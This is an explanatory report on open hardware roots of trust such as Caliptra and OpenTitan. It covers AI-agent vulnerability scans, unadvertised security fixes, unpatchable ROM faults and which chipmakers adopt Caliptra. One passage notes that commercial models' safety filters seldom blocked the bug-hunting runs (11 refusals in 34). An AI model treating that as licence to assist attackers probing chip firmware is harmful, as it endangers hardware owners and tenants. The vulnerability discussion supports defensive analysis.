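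Half is a good result for an automated search, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that code is safe. The agents often missed bugs that required knowledge of an outside standard or of what the hardware keeps across resets. Flash initially identified 18 of the 34, but its skeptical agent wrongly dismissed eight of them, including CVE-2026-11835. Repeating a scan helps, since in five runs on the runtime with Flash, the agents reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run.

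#### How much to make of the 64

There are fewer than 64 different bugs, because the researchers did not remove duplicates between runs on Caliptra's runtime. Flash's 24 findings there correspond to about 16 places in the code, and some of the other models' findings overlap with them. The total is probably between 43 and 54, based on the study's rough method of matching findings.

The maintainers also disagreed about which findings to accept. Two or more of them judged 56 of the findings on Caliptra's runtime, including results from the simpler methods, and they agreed only 51% of the time. Their agreement was −0.04 on a standard scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The main reviewer rejected 15 of the 56 and the second rejected 32. The second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the fault by itself, while the study's definition also includes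 missing safeguards, such as failing to erase a secret after use. The researchers checked the 26 disputed cases against the code and the threat model, and accepted 20. Many of the 64 may therefore be missing secondary safeguards rather than faults that would let an attacker into a working chip.

Four of the five authors did the work at Google, one of Caliptra's founders and OpenTitan's main customer. One of the four now lists Caliptra as an affiliation, and two others, Miguel Osorio and Timothy Trippel, had already worked on OpenTitan's fault defenses and Caliptra's provisioning guide. Their experience helps explain why the threat models were good, but it also means people close to the projects designed the search, decided what counted as a bug and resolved the disputes. Outsiders cannot yet check the results because the researchers are withholding the details until the projects have fixed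 the bugs.

### Fixes without an advisory

The list of 34 known bugs also shows how little the advisories cover. The researchers compiled it by reading all 295 changes to Caliptra's core firmware between the March release and October 27, 2026:

| Type of fix | Bugs | Found by the agents with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability with a CVE number | 5 | 5 |
| Security fix without a CVE number | 22 | 12 |
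| Extra hardening, such as erasing secrets from memory | 7 | 0 |

A chipmaker that followed only the advisories would have learned about five of the 34. Some of the others probably did not need an advisory. The 22 include faults in features that were still in development, and the researchers, not Caliptra's security team, classified them as security fixes.

But the line between the two groups is not obvious. Four of the 22 added a missing check that a command's sender had enough privileges. The same kind of omission contributed to the denial-of-service fault in the runtime, which did get a number, CVE-2026-7328. Chipmakers with finished chips would probably want to know about another of the 22, which concerned Caliptra's ability to grant debug access even if the fuse for the unlock key's hash was blank or erased.

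Chipmakers should therefore read the changes in every release and install updates even without an advisory. A server's owner or tenant can take the simpler step of requiring the newest firmware instead of accepting any version without a published CVE.

A verifier that checks only the security version number, which chips use to block old releases, might accept both firmware with CVE-2026-5818 and the release that fixed it, so it needs to check the firmware's hash as well. CHIPS Alliance lists the number as 0 for every firmware release from 1.0 through 2.0.x, including 2.0.2, which contains the fix. The list may be out of date, and a vendor can choose its own numbers when it signs the firmware.

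### When nobody can patch the chip

At least eight of the 29 bugs without a CVE number are in code that runs from Caliptra's ROM. So are CVE-2026-11835 and CVE-2026-11836 (the debug-unlock fault). Chips already made with that ROM will keep all of these bugs.

Chromebook owners also cannot tell whether any of the five findings in OpenTitan's RTL apply to their chips. The researchers scanned a recent version of the source, while those chips come from a design that the project first froze in 2023, and the details of the findings have been withheld.

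A verifier must first find out which chips have the faulty ROM. Caliptra's firmware version does not identify the ROM, because the same firmware runs on several ROMs. Runtime version 1.2, for example, works with ROM versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Caliptra's keys do not depend on the ROM either, so the verifier has to ask the vendor. OpenTitan's keys do depend on the ROM, but the verifier still needs the silicon creator's records to match a key to a ROM version.

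What the verifier can do next depends on the fault:

- **The fault needs a particular condition.** For CVE-2026-11835, the verifier can require control-unit firmware without known vulnerabilities.
- **Later firmware can block the attack.** The verifier can reject every chip that runs an older version. This works only if the attack cannot happen before that firmware starts.
- **The attacker needs physical access.** The owner can keep the affected chips in a guarded building and use others where strangers can reach them.
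- **The fault exposes the chip's root secret or lets unsigned code run from the start.** No report from the chip is reliable any more, since an attacker could forge a perfect one. The verifier has to reject all chips of that model for sensitive work until the owner replaces them.

The last case would be very expensive for a cloud provider that mainly used that model of processor. The provider might keep using the chips for customers who do not need protection from the server's operator. A company that wants to keep its AI model's weights secret from that operator would need to insist on different hardware.

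### Does openness make the designs safer?

Reviewers have found and fixed many faults in the open designs, but that alone does not show they are safer than closed ones. Many known bugs could mean that the code is bad or that people have searched it well. For a fair comparison, the same reviewers would have to spend the same time on a closed root of trust and publish what they found. No such study appears to be public.

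Most of the people who found these faults also did not need public source code. Microsoft could have given NCC Group private access, as makers of closed chips do when they hire reviewers. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, so its security team would have had access to the code anyway, as would the Google employees who wrote *Mjolnir*. *Mjolnir* notes that a company with secret code could run such a tool on its own computers with a downloadable model.

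Adams Bridge is the best evidence that openness helps. Its source was public, so Saarinen and other outside researchers could find weaknesses in it and dispute the designers' estimate of how hard an attack would be. The maker of a closed chip could have kept its estimate private, and few outsiders would have had enough information to challenge it.

Openness also lets outsiders see how a project handles faults. Anyone can compare NCC Group's findings with the changes that fixed them, and the researchers could count 29 fixes without a CVE number only because Caliptra's change history is public. A closed vendor can fix faults without telling its customers, who then cannot count them.

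Attackers can also use the public source to find bugs, and could search the ROM of a chip already on sale as easily as its makers can. The tool described in *Mjolnir* is public and works with commercial models. One search of Caliptra's runtime with Gemini 4 Argon cost about $31, and the models' safety filters rarely interfered, with 11 refusals in 34 runs.

Keeping the code secret would make flaws harder to find, but perhaps not for long. Hackers released an exploit for a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's closed boot ROM in 2018, and a similar flaw in Apple's boot ROM became public in 2019. Neither company could fix the flaw in devices it had already sold.

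The balance therefore depends on when the search happens. Before tape-out, the makers can fix everything they find, and extra readers can only help. The agents now check proposed changes in three of the open projects' repositories, and they checked more than 800 in four months. After tape-out, a newly discovered ROM fault helps attackers more than owners. Publishing the code well before tape-out, and repeating the searches until no new faults turn up, would give the makers most of the benefit while they can still fix the faults.

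## Which chipmakers and cloud providers use Caliptra?

AMD lists Caliptra as a feature of its newest server processors, and Axiado sells security chips that contain it. The public evidence for the other companies associated with the project is weaker. It helps to distinguish four levels of use:

1. **Support:** the company has joined the project or announced its support.
2. **Design:** it has a chip design that contains the block.
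3. **Product:** it sells or runs a named product that contains the block.
4. **Verification:** customers can check that product's Caliptra attestation themselves.

| Company | Level | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Product | Its feature list for the EPYC 9006 processors includes Caliptra. |
| Axiado | Product | It sells the AX2000 and AX3000 chips with Caliptra 1.0. |
| Google | Design, probably more | It names Caliptra as a component of its data-center hardware. |
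| Microsoft | Support, probably design | It includes Caliptra in a diagram of Azure's security architecture. |
| NVIDIA | Support | It co-founded the project and contributes to it. |
| Marvell | Support | It is helping to develop a way for Caliptra to distribute keys. |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | Support | They helped develop L.O.C.K., Caliptra's key management for drives. |

None of this evidence reaches the fourth level.

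### AMD's server processors

In October 2025, Bryankel wrote that there had been "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0, but named no products. Two months later, ABI Research analyst Menting (2025) found in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that AMD, NVIDIA, Marvell and Nuvoton had not announced any individual product lines with Caliptra. Menting expected progress to speed up in 2026.

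Both could be right, because chips take years to develop and many companies may have been designing Caliptra into products they had not yet announced. But outsiders could not check Microsoft's statement.

By August 2026, AMD listed "Integrated Caliptra" among the new features of its EPYC 9006 processors, codenamed Venice. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, the flagship version was in production in July, with servers due in the fourth quarter and other versions in 2027. AMD earns 46% of server processor revenue, so this product line could put Caliptra into a large share of new servers.

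AMD's list describes the processors' post-quantum support as "LMS only", which matches Caliptra 1.x, since version 2.0 added ML-DSA. But the list does not give the Caliptra version, and the phrase could also refer to AMD's own security processor, which is also on the list. If the version is 1.x, Caliptra works in passive mode, so it relies on AMD's closed engine for measurements but does not have the subsystem-mode faults that the project disclosed in 2026.

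Customers do not yet seem to have a way to use the Caliptra block. Someone who rents a virtual machine on an AMD processor can request an SEV-SNP report, and AMD explains how to get the matching certificate. AMD's listed documents cover this and related features, but none is about Caliptra. Several are older than the processors, so AMD may add one about Caliptra later.

To check a Caliptra report, a customer would need AMD's certificates and expected hashes for the block. The cloud provider would also have to pass the customer's requests to Caliptra and return the signed answers, so it would not be enough for AMD to publish the certificates and hashes.

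The evidence that AMD's accelerators use Caliptra is weaker. In a white paper, AMD describes a "silicon root of trust" in the Instinct MI455X that supports the SPDM attestation protocol, but the description does not mention Caliptra, and any root of trust can use SPDM. AMD's Helios AI racks combine these accelerators with a version of the EPYC 9006. The racks may therefore contain Caliptra in their main processors, but a company that wants to protect its model's weights also needs evidence about the accelerators that process them.

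### Axiado's security chips

Axiado offers its AX2000 and AX3000 chips and server control modules for sale. It integrated Caliptra 1.0 in passive mode. Menting's article did not discuss Axiado, so these products do not necessarily contradict its finding.

Only Axiado's closed engine, the Secure Vault, can access Caliptra's mailbox. The Secure Vault loads Caliptra's firmware at startup and filters every request from the rest of the chip. Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware before the Secure Vault runs it. The Secure Vault does not need Caliptra's private keys for this, but it can stop a verifier's request from reaching Caliptra.

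In a separate announcement, Axiado calls Caliptra "an option" in the product family, which fits with the setting that lets customers bypass it.

Axiado's demonstration with AMD servers does not show whether customers can check the Caliptra block, because the Axiado chip requested evidence from the server. Axiado does not explain how a customer would get the chip's certificates or expected hashes.

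### Google's and Microsoft's own hardware

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra as a component that provides attestation and a unique identity for "each silicon package". This is better evidence of use than project membership because Google is describing its own infrastructure, but the document does not identify which chips contain Caliptra.

Google's Ironwood AI accelerator may use Caliptra. In a conference presentation, Google (2025) said the chip has an "integrated root-of-trust". That could mean Caliptra, but it could also mean Titan, which Google developed, or OpenTitan's Darjeeling, which Google helped develop.

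The evidence that Microsoft uses Caliptra is a little weaker. Microsoft's August 2025 Hot Chips presentation included Caliptra in a diagram of Azure's system architecture, next to hardware such as Azure Boost, which handles networking and storage. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Hardware Security to Help Thwart the World's 3rd Largest GDP* reports that the talk covered Caliptra 2.0. That version's specification had come out only the month before, so Microsoft was probably describing a plan for most of its servers.

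In a blog post from the same year, however, Microsoft describes Azure Boost and the Integrated HSM as parts of Azure, but mentions Caliptra as a contribution to the open-source community. On its page about custom chips, Microsoft lists the Maia 200 accelerator, the Cobalt 200 processor, the Integrated HSM and the Boost DPU, but does not mention Caliptra in its short descriptions of them.

Either company could be using Caliptra to check its own servers without telling tenants. This would protect the company against altered firmware, as Cerberus does in Azure, but tenants could not use it to check the servers themselves.

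### Companies that contribute but have not named a product

NVIDIA is the most important of these because its accelerators run so much of the world's AI. Its engineers wrote the ownership-transfer specification and found a serious fault in Caliptra's firmware. But Menting reports that NVIDIA puts its own closed root of trust in each family of chips and wants to keep both that and Caliptra as options.

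NVIDIA's attestation documents also focus on its own certificates. The company does not support third-party attestation certificates on its external roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2026). In its GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA certifies the signing key whether it is in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM. The company is now extending its attestation service to whole racks of its Vera Rubin hardware, according to the description of a June 2026 talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference. NVIDIA could connect Caliptra to this service, but it would have to change a system that already works for its customers.

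Google and AMD are working on a less restrictive approach. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk in its program for the October OCP summit in which Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD propose a standard way for a chip to create a new key pair and request a certificate for it. The request would tie the new key to the chip's existing identity and measurements, so a data-center operator or even a tenant could issue the certificate. The speakers expected Caliptra to adopt the method, which could make the fourth level, verification by customers, much easier to reach.

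Menting calls Marvell an "implied" adopter. At the same summit, Marvell's Craig Barner was due to present a design in which Caliptra would supply every encryption key used by the rest of a chip, such as those for memory and network traffic. Chipmakers now often handle these keys separately in each part of the chip. The design would give them a reason to include Caliptra even if nobody asked for attestation, but it is not evidence of a Marvell product that uses Caliptra.

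The drive makers' contribution, L.O.C.K., is still new. CHIPS Alliance released it in October 2025 without naming a drive that contains it. A year later, two Samsung engineers were due to speak about using L.O.C.K. to meet the US standard for cryptographic modules, including lessons from "ongoing compliance efforts". That suggests Samsung is working toward a product. The evidence linking Kioxia and Solidigm to L.O.C.K. is that they helped develop it.

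### Do Google and Microsoft require Caliptra from suppliers?

The claim that they do comes from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, which spoke to "a few engineers" at the 2022 OCP summit. It reported that both companies would require Caliptra in all the processor, networking, memory-controller and storage-controller chips supplied to their data centers. The report was a prediction and did not quote a written rule.

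Microsoft's 2022 announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, shows a similar ambition in its heading "Integrating trust into every chip". The CHIPS Alliance specification is also meant to define functions that "must be implemented" in the main chip of any device in a cloud platform. But a specification does not bind a supplier unless a buyer puts it in a contract, and contracts for server chips are usually confidential. A supplier could also provide the same functions with a different design.

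It seems unlikely that Google and Microsoft strictly require Caliptra in every chip so far, because both buy accelerators from NVIDIA, which still promotes its own roots of trust. They may have exempted NVIDIA or decided to apply the requirement only to later designs. NVIDIA may also have included Caliptra in a chip without announcing it.

Buyers with this much power matter more than a long list of supporters. A chipmaker that chooses to add Caliptra pays for the work, but much of the benefit goes to the cloud provider, which can check different suppliers' chips in the same way. The chipmaker may even lose money because vendors, as Menting notes, often charge extra for hardware security features. It has a much better reason to do the work if it would otherwise lose a large order.

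According to SemiAnalysis, Google and Microsoft wanted different roots of trust in their own and their partners' chips, and AMD tried to reconcile the requests. This seems to be how AMD became involved in Caliptra. A single shared block would presumably be less work for AMD than one for each customer.

A contract that required only a chip containing Caliptra would also let the supplier leave the block unused. A cloud provider could specify the version and mode, require the chip to use Caliptra for its reports, and ask for the certificates and expected hashes. To help tenants, the contract would also have to let the provider share the certificates and hashes with them.

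Suppliers have reason to be wary of such requirements, because they could have to include a design that two of their largest customers help control, while they themselves have no vote on changes to it.

### Why some companies keep their own designs

Amazon and Intel have established alternatives to Caliptra. Menting describes Amazon's Nitro as a hardware root of trust within a proprietary system. However, Amazon has published some of the software for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments for sensitive data. Intel has Boot Guard, as well as TDX, which protects virtual machines.

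Menting does not give either company's reasons for keeping its own design, but some are easy to guess. Amazon can put Nitro in all of its own servers, so it can keep them consistent without negotiating with other companies. Intel has spent years developing its security features and sells them as part of its processors. A shared block would make it harder for both companies to change the design on their own schedule.

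Caliptra's founders deliberately left companies little room to differentiate their versions. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD said Caliptra was "not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". Microsoft's Bryan Kelly argued that companies often weaken a good security technology by adding unrelated functions to it. A chipmaker that wants to advertise a better root of trust than its competitors have must therefore build the extra features outside Caliptra.

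Intel has shown some interest in Caliptra. It is a member of CHIPS Alliance, and its employee Dirk Blevins was due to join an October 2026 panel about protecting AI workloads at sites run by different companies. Caliptra was one of the technologies on the agenda, but taking part in the panel does not necessarily mean that Intel plans to use it.

Companies can also use open and proprietary roots of trust together. The EPYC 9006 has both Caliptra and an improved version of AMD's own root of trust. Menting expects open and proprietary designs to coexist, with cloud providers deciding much of the direction.

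### Closed products that support the specification

Rambus, which licenses chip designs to other companies, sells Caliptra users two kinds of product that differ in how much the buyer can inspect.

The first is a closed root of trust that imitates Caliptra. Rambus's *Root of Trust and Root of Security IP* lists Caliptra "emulation" among the features of the company's RT-600 series, and its *Going Beyond the Requirements of a Root of Trust for Measurement* promotes one of these cores, the RT-660, for the same uses as Caliptra. Such a chip may answer a verifier in the expected format, but an outsider can't learn how Rambus's circuit produces the answer by reviewing the public Caliptra code.

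The second product, which Rambus announced in September 2026, works alongside an unmodified copy of the open Caliptra core. According to Design & Reuse's copy of the announcement, *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*, Rambus's part handles communication between Caliptra, the main processor and other components, and adds defenses against side-channel and fault attacks.

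A buyer of the second product can read the code for Caliptra's key derivation and signatures, but not the code for the Rambus part that handles Caliptra's communication. A fault in that part could matter even if Caliptra works perfectly. Axiado's Secure Vault is similar, so open cores inside closed engines may become common.

Rambus describes the newer product as "supporting the Caliptra specification", a phrase that would also fit a closed imitation. Buyers should ask whether the chip contains the unmodified public RTL and which component signs its attestation reports.

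### What adoption costs

Caliptra is free to license, as *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra* (Shah, 2022) reported at the project's launch. The main costs come from integrating, certifying and maintaining it.

Caliptra takes up little of a large chip's area. The original core occupies a quarter of a square millimeter, about 0.03% of an 800-square-millimeter accelerator. The share is larger in a small drive controller, and the complete subsystem in version 2.x needs more space. In passive mode, the chip still needs its own security engine, so Caliptra adds to the total area.

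**Missing parts** can take more work. In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, the supplier eMemory describes what a chipmaker still has to find. Factory programming physically changes ordinary fuses, so an attacker with an electron microscope can read their contents. The random-number source has to meet NIST's requirements, and one that a chipmaker develops itself may be unstable. If the fuses, random-number source and PUF come from different suppliers, engineers also have to connect and test several interfaces.

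eMemory sells a combined product for these tasks, so it has an interest in making the alternatives sound difficult. But CHIPS Alliance also leaves these parts to the chipmaker. eMemory's product can derive the UDS from differences between chips, which would avoid writing a secret at the factory. The chipmaker would then depend on one closed component for its random numbers, stored keys and possibly the chip's identity.

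Chipmakers face a difficult schedule because the Caliptra project can release new versions faster than they can finish products. Version 2.1 came out in October 2025, and its developers were due to present version 2.2 a year later. The new version can receive startup firmware over USB. Google, Microsoft and lowRISC have also expanded its tests. A chipmaker may delay its product by waiting for these improvements, but it cannot change the hardware later if it goes ahead without them.

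Chipmakers are still responsible for getting their chips certified. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra "FIPS 140-3 Ready", which means it is designed to meet the standard, not that every chip containing it has passed. L.O.C.K. adds its own requirements, and Samsung's engineers planned to explain how to close the gaps between those requirements and the standard. A chip's certificate also may not cover its Caliptra block. Axiado, for example, advertises certified cryptographic services for the Secure Vault.

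Small companies may be at the greatest disadvantage in getting support. The Caliptra project holds a weekly call, but a chipmaker with a production problem may need someone who has promised to fix it. AMD can employ its own specialists. Rambus offers smaller companies drivers, help with certification and support throughout a product's life, so they may end up paying for a closed product in order to use Caliptra, which is free and open.
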